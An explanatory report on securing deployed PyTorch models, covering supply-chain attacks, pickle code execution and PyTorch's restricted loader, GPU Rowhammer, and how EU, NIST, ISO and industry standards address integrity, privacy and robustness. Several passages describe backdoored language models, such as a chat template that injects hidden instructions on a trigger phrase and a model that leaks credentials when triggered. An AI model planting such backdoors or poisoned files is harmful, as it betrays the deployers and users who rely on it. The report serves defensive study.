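# Cryptographic and Statistical Guarantees for PyTorch Models, and the Security Standards That Call for Them

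## What a deployed PyTorch model is made of and what counts as a guarantee

PyTorch is an open-source software library for building, training and running neural networks. Researchers at Facebook released it in 2017, and the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has managed it since 2022. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections based on example data, and deploying the finished model means using it to handle real requests. A deployed model is a collection of files and programs from several suppliers, and an attacker who alters one of them may change what the model does.

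A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a claim about a model or system that follows from a proof, a cryptographic check or a statistical bound, under stated assumptions. Cryptography can show that a file has not changed since its maker approved it. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, can show that a network gives the same answer for every input in a given range. Statistics can bound how often a model makes mistakes. Standards bodies and industry groups write security requirements for AI systems, but mostly as processes, tests and documents. Whether a requirement can be based on a guarantee depends a good deal on which part of the system it concerns.

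### The parts, from training to production

Suppose a hospital wants to sort incoming letters by department. Its engineers download an open-weight language model (one whose maker publishes the weights) and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on several thousand old letters. They then shrink the model to fit a cheaper processor and make it available through a web service.

The engineers start by installing PyTorch and the packages it depends on. An attacker who targets this step usually wants to run code. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index most Python programmers use to install software. PyTorch's nightly test builds needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but the installer gave PyPI precedence and fetched the malicious one. According to PyTorch (2022), it read the user's SSH keys and the first 1,000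 files in the home directory, then sent them out in encrypted network look-ups. Users of the stable releases were not affected. PyTorch Lightning, a popular add-on that organises training code, was compromised in April 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), a copy of the maker's advisory in a public vulnerability database, lists two versions with code that harvested credentials. A genuine copy of PyTorch can also be vulnerable. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a flaw that let a crafted model file corrupt memory even when the user had switched on the restricted loading option.

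The old letters are the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which someone inserts or modifies training examples. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers may also want to steal the letters because they contain patients' names, and a trained model can leak parts of its training data to people who only send it queries.

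After training, PyTorch saves the weights to a file. Its long-time default, Python's pickle format, can run code during loading, so an attacker can use the file to deliver a malicious program as well as to change the weights. A competitor might want to copy the file. To see how freely developers use suspect files, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code on GitHub. One flagged classifier appeared in 449 code repositories, and other developers had fine-tuned 24 further models from it. The count overstates the danger somewhat, because the most-referenced flagged model is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests. None of the recurring code patterns the researchers extracted included a check of where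 the model came from.

Weights need model code, which specifies the calculation that uses them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, can fetch this code from the model's own repository if the developer sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. Nguyen and colleagues found developers setting it in the same call that loaded a flagged model. A configuration file supplies further details, such as the number of layers. The same study cites work on malicious configuration files that trigger code during loading, even when the weights are unchanged.

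Two smaller parts process the user's text before it reaches the network. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number, so anyone who alters it can change the input the network receives. The chat template is a short program that runs at every request and arranges the conversation in the layout the model learned in training. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed only this program, making it add hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appeared. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and they measured no loss without it.

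The hospital's engineers made its smaller model by quantizing the weights, storing each with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Many teams instead download a copy that a stranger has quantized. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in April 2026 in GGUF alone, a format that packs quantized weights, tokenizer and template together. The original makers typically publish only full-precision weights, so deployers often trust a middleman who can change any part of the package.

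The serving software receives requests and passes them to the model. An attacker who breaks into it can read every request, take the weights or swap in another model. Old serving software is a risk because it may no longer receive security patches. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe, the project's own model server, states that no further patches are planned.

The bottom layer is the hardware, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips in which a program activates one row of cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and a stored bit flips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used it to flip bits in model weights on an NVIDIA A6000. Weights in the common 16-bit format have a five-bit exponent. Flipping its top bit multiplies a small weight by 65,536, which turns 0.01 into about 655. One such flip in each of five image models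 cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. The flip happens in memory, so the file on disk would still have passed any check.

That experiment ran with error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off, and NVIDIA advised switching it on. ECC repairs one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but three can go undetected. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a faster way of hammering that produced multi-bit errors on an A6000 with ECC on, and used them to gain privileges the attacking program should not have had. The attacker needs to run programs on the same GPU. This is realistic where a cloud company lets several customers take turns on one card, but much less so for a hospital that owns its machine and controls what runs on it.

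Some attackers touch none of these parts. NIST lists query access as a separate attacker capability, alongside control over training data, model parameters, source code and inputs. An attacker might word a letter so that it goes to the wrong department, or send thousands of queries to reconstruct the training letters or copy the model.

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The most common hash function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit in the usual text encoding, begins 185f8db3. If the model's maker publishes a hash, the hospital can compute the hash of its download and compare the two. This check catches a damaged file. It also catches a tampered one if the published hash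 is genuine, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash.

A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to a key. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the maker picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3 as the public key. The maker keeps a second exponent, 7, secret. The exponents fit together so that raising any number below 33 to the 7th power, then raising the result to the 3rd, returns the original number, as long as only the remainder after dividing by 33 is kept each time.

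Suppose the file's hash is 4. The maker computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves remainder 16, and publishes 16 as the signature. The hospital computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves remainder 4, and this matches the hash of its download. Had someone altered the file so that its hash became 5, the comparison would fail. To forge a signature an attacker would need the secret 7, which is easy to find for anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11. Real keys use a product of more than 600 digits, and no known method factors such numbers on today's computers. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it, for reasons the toy version hides.)

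A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved the hash, but not who that holder is. To establish that, the hospital needs a trustworthy link between the public key and a name. This is commonly a certificate, in which a third party signs a statement that the key belongs to a certain company. With the signature and this link, a customer can check a model's origin and integrity, which is NVIDIA's stated purpose for signing the models in its own catalogue.

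A matching hash or a valid signature does not guarantee anything about how a model behaves. When PyTorch warned users about torchtriton, it published the SHA-256 hash of the malicious program, which begins 2385b294. A file that matches this hash is practically certain to be the malware. Knowing the publisher does not guarantee safety either. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the 2026 uploads to a takeover of the publisher's account, although the last update to the maker's advisory listed the root cause as still under investigation. An attacker who also steals the signing key can sign the malicious version so that it passes every check.

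A maker can also sign a bad model with its own key, knowingly or not. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, describes a small model in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When given its trigger, the model disclosed a project's credentials. A signature from ProjectDiscovery on that file would still be valid. Tests, by contrast, show how a model behaves on the inputs tried, but cannot establish whether it is the model its maker released. For this reason, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior," in guidance that Markovic reports.

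### Four kinds of assurance

Cryptographic assurance depends on problems being hard to solve and keys being kept safe. Since there are more possible files than hashes, different files with the same SHA-256 hash must exist, but the best general method of finding a pair needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second. NIST contrasts cryptography, with its formal proofs of security, with machine learning, where the widely used algorithms have no comparable proofs and most defences are empirical. The contrast is fair, but nobody has proved that the problems behind everyday hashes and signatures are hard. Researchers believe they are because decades of attacks have failed.

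A formal proof covers every case within its terms. Suppose the sorter sends a letter to cardiology when the score 2a − b exceeds 1, where a and b are two measured features of the letter. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, the score lies between 1.2 and 1.8, so every letter in that range goes to cardiology. No amount of testing would establish this for all the values in between. However, the proof is about a mathematical model of the software and assumes that the model is faithful. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change a result. In double-precision arithmetic, 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 1 gives 1 when the machine works from left to right, and 0 when it adds the 1 to −10²⁰ first. A proof that treats the weights as exact real numbers may therefore miss behavior that rounding causes on the GPU.

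Statistical assurance depends on how the data were sampled, and it comes with a confidence level. If the engineers draw 1,000 letters at random from the hospital's post and the model sorts them all correctly, they can state with 95% confidence that it missorts fewer than 3 in 1,000. If the true error rate were 0.3% or more, the model would sort all 1,000 correctly less than 5% of the time. The bound applies to letters drawn at random from the same stream, so it does not cover a letter written to fool the model.

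Procedural assurance means that people followed a process and an auditor inspected the records. The process might require two engineers to review each release, or the signing key to stay on a locked device. This is not a guarantee in the strict sense, because people skip steps and records can be wrong, but the other kinds of assurance still depend on it. A signature provides little assurance if the key was stored on a shared laptop, and a confidence level is not valid if someone dropped the difficult letters from the sample.

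### Integrity, privacy and robustness

Different communities use these words differently. For NIST, an integrity violation is an attack that makes a model produce the predictions the attacker wants, so a letter worded to trick the model counts even though no file has changed. In most of computer security, integrity means that data are free of unauthorised changes, which hashes and signatures can check. The table below uses this second sense.

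NIST uses "privacy" to cover leaks about a model's weights and design as well as its training data. Even if the training data is encrypted during training, people who query the finished model may still extract information about it. The most useful precise claim about privacy concerns a single person's records. NIST also defines robustness broadly, as the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy generally. Researchers who prove properties of neural networks usually use the term more narrowly, to mean that small changes to an input leave the model's answer unchanged.

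| Property | The claim one would want | Assurance that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Every file the server loads, including code, configuration, tokenizer and template, has a hash that the named maker signed. | Cryptographic, with procedures to keep the signing key safe. It does not cover bits that flip in memory after loading. |
| Privacy | Adding or removing one person's records changes the probability of any result of training by no more than a stated bound. | Formal proof about the training method (differential privacy), if the code follows the method and its random noise is sound. |
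| Robustness | For a given input, no alteration within a stated size changes the model's answer. | Formal proof, or a statistical bound at a stated confidence (certified robustness). Ordinary test accuracy cannot support it. |

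## What standards bodies and practitioners ask for

Security requirements for AI systems appear in laws, technical standards and industry guidance. Laws bind everyone they cover, technical standards are voluntary until a law or a customer's contract requires them, and companies may ignore industry guidance. The European Union's law has the heaviest penalties, but the standard that should supply its technical detail is still a draft.

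### The EU AI Act and its draft security standard

The main security rule in the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, is Article 15(5). It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first. A program that only sorts a hospital's letters by department would probably fall outside it. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and providers must take measures against five kinds of attack "where appropriate". The article doesn't specify which techniques would satisfy the rule or how resistant a system must be. Providers who break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

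EU law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards. Under the European Commission's request for AI Act standards, a high-risk system that conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. A provider may choose other measures, but without this presumption it has to show that they are adequate.

The standards are late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work jointly on AI. Both bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the high-risk rules through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 15(5) will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such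 as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the legal effect of one standard, EN 18286, to 14 October 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies how a provider should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Even full compliance gives a provider no presumption about the security of its model, because the standard offers procedural assurance and corresponds to a separate duty in Article 17.

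The standard meant for Article 15(5) has the number prEN 18282, where "pr" marks a draft. The text of May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), applies to high-risk systems over their whole life cycle, though other providers may use it too. It takes its five groups of threats from the article:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components, such as a base model that the provider downloaded;
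- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data, the model's parameters or its hidden instructions;
- exploitation of flaws in the model itself.

For each group, the draft has requirements under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. If somebody tried to slip altered letters into a training set, for example, the requirements would cover keeping the letters out, noticing them, reacting to them, removing the cause and limiting the damage. CEN-CENELEC defines a control as a measure that contains the consequences of an attack over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. Another part of the draft covers generative models, including large language models.

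Principle 4 of the draft states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". The stated aim is to mitigate attacks in proportion to the risk and in line with the state of the art, and Principle 3 lets a provider justify an alternative where a technique is not reasonably attainable. This is realistic, since no known method protects a large model against every attack, and it is compatible with narrower guarantees, such as a signature check on a base model. According to its scope, the draft also provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. These would be very useful to a provider choosing between measures, but only a sample of the draft is free. DIN, the German standards body, sells the full text from €149.80 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

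The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. The malicious torchtriton package reached users through Python's ordinary installer, so it would fall under other standards, as would, probably, Rowhammer attacks on a GPU's memory. The draft also has no normative references, which are outside documents that a standard makes part of its own requirements, so it does not require providers to follow any particular external standard for signing models or verifying neural networks.

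CEN-CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 to public enquiry on 7 May 2026. In an enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote, and DIN accepted German comments until 15 July. The standard had not been published by 21 October, when the Parliament's researchers still counted every AI Act standard except EN 18286 as under development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists prEN 18282 as unfinished. The planned publication date is 12 January 2027, but that date comes from a catalogue entry written before the enquiry ended.

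A second, formal vote normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the bodies skip this vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it for prEN 18282, the first edition may keep weaknesses reviewers have already pointed out. The Commission would still have to cite the standard for it to take legal effect. EN 18286 was cited about a year after its enquiry began. At that pace, prEN 18282 would take legal effect around May 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk rules apply.

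The separate standard for robustness is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026, only sixteen months before those rules apply. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to improve transparency around the standards bodies' work.

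None of this covers the makers of general-purpose models, such as the open-weight language model a hospital might start from. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission points to a voluntary code of practice, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity.

### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI, a third European standards body, works mainly on telecommunications and finished its AI security standard sooner. In April 2025 it published a technical specification, TS 104 223, which built on a voluntary code from the British government. It published a full European standard based on the specification, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard is voluntary and covers AI systems of any risk class. Its thirteen principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data. Because the Official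 Journal has not cited the standard for the AI Act, following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5).

EN 304 223 is more concrete about integrity than the AI Act is. It calls for developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they make available, so that recipients can check the components. A developer could follow this provision by posting the hash on the download page, which gives no protection if an attacker takes over that page.

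EN 304 223's provisions on privacy and robustness are much looser. Under them, developers should ensure that a model's outputs do not let users reconstruct training data or non-public details of the model, and should design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. A proof of robustness needs a precise limit on what the attacker may change, which the standard does not set.

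### NIST's guidance in the United States

NIST's AI guidance is voluntary for private companies unless a contract requires it, but federal agencies must use SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as giving each user only the access they need.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2 E2025, is final and provides the common vocabulary. It gives each type of attack an identification number that other documents can cite. It also explains what defences can and cannot do, including formal verification against altered inputs and differential privacy against leaks about individuals, but does not require anyone to use them.

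NIST's most concrete recommendations on integrity are in SP 800-218A, a final document from July 2024 that adapts its general advice on secure software development to generative AI and other large models. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, SP 800-218A is meant to identify the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for protecting them. It recommends that developers provide hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, track where they came from, and check training data for signs of poisoning before use. A hash alone satisfies the first recommendation. For developers who use signatures, SP 800-218A doesn't specify a signature scheme or how a customer should learn that a key belongs to the developer.

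The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, is at an earlier stage. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it the following month. The draft applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes widely used by companies, to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A typical outcome is that stored data stay confidential, intact and available. The framework does not require a particular method, so an organisation can meet this outcome with encryption and signatures or with locked rooms and backups.

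NIST is also preparing overlays for AI, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to a particular use. Its project page has been titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since 20 October 2026. The change follows an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), under which federal agencies replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Documents already issued keep their wording.

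The project page lists five use cases but has draft text for only one, predictive AI, in the form of an annotated outline from January 2026. The overlays for generative AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers do not yet have outlines. In the predictive AI outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish a full draft of that overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). As of October, the project page lists no such draft. NIST's target for the whole series was 2027, "pending available resources".

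The outline still gives a good idea of how the overlays will work. It assumes that an organisation already has SP 800-53's controls for moderate-impact systems in place, and adds what predictive AI needs in two example uses: predicting equipment failures from sensor data and screening résumés. For each control, NIST may change the wording of the requirement, recommend a value where SP 800-53 leaves a blank, or add explanation. The summary table covers eleven sample controls. NIST plans to add explanation to all of them and recommend a value for one (how to scan for vulnerabilities), but doesn't plan to change any of the requirements. The overlay may therefore be mostly advice on how to read existing controls.

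NIST also proposes to include some controls that come close to guarantees: differential privacy, provenance, component authenticity and formal correspondence. Under the formal correspondence control in SP 800-53, a developer shows by proof, as far as feasible, that a formal specification agrees with the security policy. The integrity control, SI-07, calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and data. It is weaker than it sounds because NIST's explanation in SP 800-53 accepts parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks as well as cryptographic hashes. The first two catch accidental damage, but an attacker can easily alter a file so that it still passes them.

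SP 800-53 has stricter options that the January list omits. One addition to SI-07 requires cryptographic checks, and a control named Signed Components blocks the installation of software without an approved signature. NIST described the list as incomplete and invited suggestions, so a later draft could easily add both.

### International standards and industry guidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards. Their counterpart to prEN 18282 is ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was also still a draft in May 2026, although CEN-CENELEC had already used its definition of data poisoning in prEN 18282. A companion document on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091, was in draft in 2025. Both are guidance documents, so even their final versions would recommend measures without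 requiring them.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify an organisation against them. One of its controls has the organisation define and document a process for recording where its data came from. This makes it more likely that records exist, but an organisation can meet the control without cryptographically signing them, so someone who can edit the records may still change them unnoticed.

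ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, comes much closer to a guarantee in the strict sense. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* gives its scope as how to select, apply and manage such methods to prove robustness properties. A third part, on statistical methods, was in development in 2025. Part 2 helps an engineer state a robustness property precisely and prove it, but the engineer has to decide what size of change matters. For photographs, that might be a small change in the brightness of every pixel, but what counts as a small change to a letter is much less clear.

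Practitioners' guidance tends to name techniques more readily, perhaps because it isn't legally enforced. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes supply-chain attacks, poisoning and leaks of sensitive information in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It recommends signatures and file hashes to check models from outside suppliers, and differential privacy as one way to limit leaks. OWASP's volunteers have also contributed material to ISO/IEC 27090 and the European security standard. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, publishes advice on the AI supply chain, including a paper on signing.

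In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA issued joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Markovic reports that the guidance sorts the risks into five categories, from cybersecurity to bias, and 30 narrower types. It starts from the point that a company that downloads the weights also takes over much of the work of protecting the model. A provider that runs a model as an online service can filter requests and watch for misuse. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's built-in safeguards, and fine-tuning or compression may weaken them by accident without reducing the model's performance.

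Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signing to confirm that a file matches the one its maker published. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. This rule is sensible because many models are unsigned, and it lets a team proceed while keeping the gap visible to whoever approves the system. However, a team can follow the guidance and still deploy a file of unknown origin. NVIDIA signs each model in its own catalogue with one signature that covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer, but this doesn't help a customer who downloads a third party's quantized copy elsewhere.

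### Mechanisms, thresholds and processes

A requirement can specify a mechanism that an outsider can check, such as a digital signature. It can go further and set a measurable threshold, such as the largest change to an input that must not change the model's output. Or it can call for a process and let the organisation choose the mechanism and threshold.

The lack of thresholds matters most for privacy. Differential privacy uses a number called epsilon (ε) to limit one person's influence on the results. In its simplest form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1, but when ε = 100 it has 44 digits, which amounts to no protection. NIST's differential privacy control calls for random noise in the results but sets no value for epsilon, so a system with either value could satisfy it.

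Standards bodies can reasonably leave out numerical thresholds, because a threshold that suits a résumé screener may be meaningless for a sensor, and techniques change faster than committees can revise a standard. But a standard could at least require providers to choose a threshold, publish it and show that their system meets it. Buyers could then compare products that conform to the same standard.

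The table classes the main requirements by what their published wording specifies. None of them sets a measurable threshold.

| Document and status | Requirement | Kind | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5): law, high-risk rules apply from December 2027 | Measures against five kinds of attack, where appropriate | Process only | Which measures, and how much resistance is enough |
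| prEN 18282: draft | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack | Process only; the scope promises objective criteria | Justifying any alternative measures |
| EN 304 223: final, voluntary | Release hashes of model components | Named mechanism | How recipients obtain a genuine hash |
| EN 304 223: final, voluntary | Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks | Process only | Which attacks, and of what size |
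| SP 800-218A: final, voluntary | Provide hashes or signatures for a model and its components | Named mechanism | Choice between the two, and how to link keys to names |
| Cyber AI Profile: preliminary draft, voluntary | Achieve general security outcomes | Process only | All techniques |
| SP 800-53 overlay for predictive AI: outline | Detect unauthorised changes (SI-07) | Process only | Whether the check is cryptographic |
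| SP 800-53 overlay for predictive AI: outline | Differential privacy (SI-19(06)) | Named mechanism | The value of epsilon |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2: final, voluntary | Prove robustness with formal methods | Named mechanism | The property and the size of change |
| ISO/IEC 42001: final, voluntary | Define a process for recording where data came from | Process only | Whether anyone can verify the records |
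| OWASP list for language models: 2025 edition, voluntary | Check outside models with signatures and hashes | Named mechanism | Which signers to trust |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance: October 2026, voluntary | Verify a model's signature, or record an open risk | Named mechanism | Whether to deploy an unsigned model |

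## Loading a model file without running hidden code

Loading a model from a pickle file runs a program stored in the file, even when the model's hash and signature are valid. A team can restrict what this program may do, scan the file before loading it, or use a format that contains no program.

### A pickle file is a program

Pickle can save almost any Python object, from a list of numbers to a whole model with its settings. It does so by storing instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python has a small interpreter that carries them out. The interpreter keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values where items go on and come off at the top. To rebuild a tensor, the block of numbers in which PyTorch keeps weights, the instructions do roughly this:

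1. Import PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors and put it on the stack.
2. Put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the tensor's shape and where its numbers are.
3. Take the function and arguments off the stack, call the function, and put the result on the stack.
4. Stop and return whatever is on top.

The format does not restrict step 1 to PyTorch's functions. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument, and the interpreter will call it in the same way. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, the file stores only a function's name and module, not its code. This hardly limits an attacker, because every Python installation already includes functions that run commands or execute text as code.

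PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that a PyTorch model file is a ZIP archive. The raw weights are in separate entries, and one entry, `data.pkl`, holds the pickle program that puts them together. Almost all of a large model file is therefore harmless numbers, but the pickle program can do anything that the user who loads the file can do.

Loading an untrusted pickle file is as risky as running an untrusted program, and Python's documentation warns users to "only unpickle data you trust". Hidden code in the file runs during loading, so testing the model's accuracy afterwards is too late to prevent harm. The code can also return a working model, so the user may notice nothing. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face with code that collects details of the machine, steals credentials, or opens a connection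 through which the attacker can type commands.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's main defence is an option called `weights_only`. It replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a stricter one that lets a file use only the functions and classes on an allowlist. The list covers those needed to rebuild plain tensors, the dictionaries that hold them and some simple types. If a file uses any other name, loading stops with an error, and a file can never make the loader import new modules.

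For over two years, users had to turn the option on. PyTorch (2025) made it the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, and called this a security improvement that would break compatibility with older code. The project had warned of the change since version 2.4 and first tried it in nightly builds. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the forum post announcing the new default, explains that the old one could import and execute arbitrary functions.

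The restricted loader is meant to let a file call only functions on the list. This guarantees safety only if the loader enforces the list correctly and nobody can combine the permitted functions into something harmful. The first condition has already failed. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025), published on 18 April 2025, describes a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that could let a crafted model file run an attacker's code even with `weights_only` switched on. PyTorch's documentation had presented this setting as safe, so people who knew the dangers of pickle used it. The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found the flaw. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected.

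Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and came out eleven weeks before the advisory, so teams that updated promptly were already protected by then. Teams that stayed on 2.5.1 and switched the option on by hand, as the documentation advised, were still exposed.

Zhou also found the memory-corruption flaw of January 2026 mentioned earlier. The restricted loader did not properly check some pickle instructions, or whether a tensor's declared size matched the data in the file. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an attacker might have been able to run code this way too. PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists versions up to 2.9.1 as affected and 2.10.0 as the fix. The change of default in 2.6 therefore did not remove the risk, and a team that relies on the restricted loader has to keep PyTorch up to date.

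PyTorch now states that the option does not protect against files designed to crash or stall the program, and that further memory corruption is possible. Even a file that loads cleanly can produce an unexpected object, such as a tensor of positions that point outside the memory set aside for it, which causes trouble when other code uses the tensor.

### Models the restricted loader rejects

An allowlist also blocks harmless models that need a function not on the list. To see how often this happens, Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By March 2025 there were 16,661 of these, and 44.9% contained a model in pickle format. The 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle had over 400 million downloads a month. The researchers tried to analyse the 1,500 most popular of these and succeeded with 1,426. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one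 model used a function or class that the restricted loader forbids by default. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

The 36 distinct forbidden names were mostly ordinary, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy, which Python programmers use for numerical work. The default list of allowed names is therefore too narrow for much legitimate use, though a user can extend it. When the restricted loader rejects a file, the error message includes the name of the blocked function and instructions for allowing it. The message also states that loading the file with the option off "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code. A developer with a deadline may well turn the option off, since the alternative is to judge whether an unfamiliar function is safe.

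A library can switch off the restricted loader, and its users may not know. Kellas and colleagues describe a model with over a million downloads that picks out names in English text. Its documentation tells users to load it through a library called flair, which switches the restricted loader off because flair's models need functions outside the list. An organisation can prevent this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which keeps the restricted loader on for every call to PyTorch's loading function. Flair's models would then fail with an error, and somebody would have to decide whether to trust them.

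PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate allowlist for each library. It analyzes the source code of the library's model class to identify the kinds of object a model can contain and the functions that rebuild them, then does the same for those objects until it finds nothing new. This produces a list of names a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. A modified interpreter enforces both lists when somebody loads a model.

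If a file imports a name that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets many harmless files load even though they contain leftover training records that are not needed to run the model.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier studies of Hugging Face and the researchers built the other two. They ran PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners on the same models:

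| Tool | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 | 0 |

All 95 harmless models that the restricted loader blocked came from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote, and two versions of the image-recognition system YOLO. The loader accepted every harmless model from the other twelve libraries. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 blocked flair models and 10 of the 14 from PyAnnote, but only 19 of the 63 from YOLO. Many teams can therefore use the restricted loader without losing any harmless models, but PickleBall only partly solves the problem for teams that use YOLO.

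PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but most of them were attacks that had already been caught, so future attacks may not resemble them. Its guarantee also depends on a correct analysis of the library's code, which is hard in Python because a program can change its objects while it runs. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis worked properly. They also leave open whether an attacker could do harm using only permitted functions, although they knew of no such attack.

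### What scanners catch and miss

A scanner examines a model file and reports suspicious contents. Most scanners read the file without running it and compare the functions it references with a denylist of dangerous ones. ModelScan mainly uses this method. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on its hub, combines a denylist with an allowlist, and Fickling relies on an allowlist. ModelTracer instead loads the file and monitors what the file does, so its users need an isolated machine.

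A clean scan means only that the scanner recognised nothing dangerous. No denylist can name every function that might be misused, and attackers can evade scanners. An allowlist gives a much stronger guarantee because it blocks even the functions that nobody has thought about.

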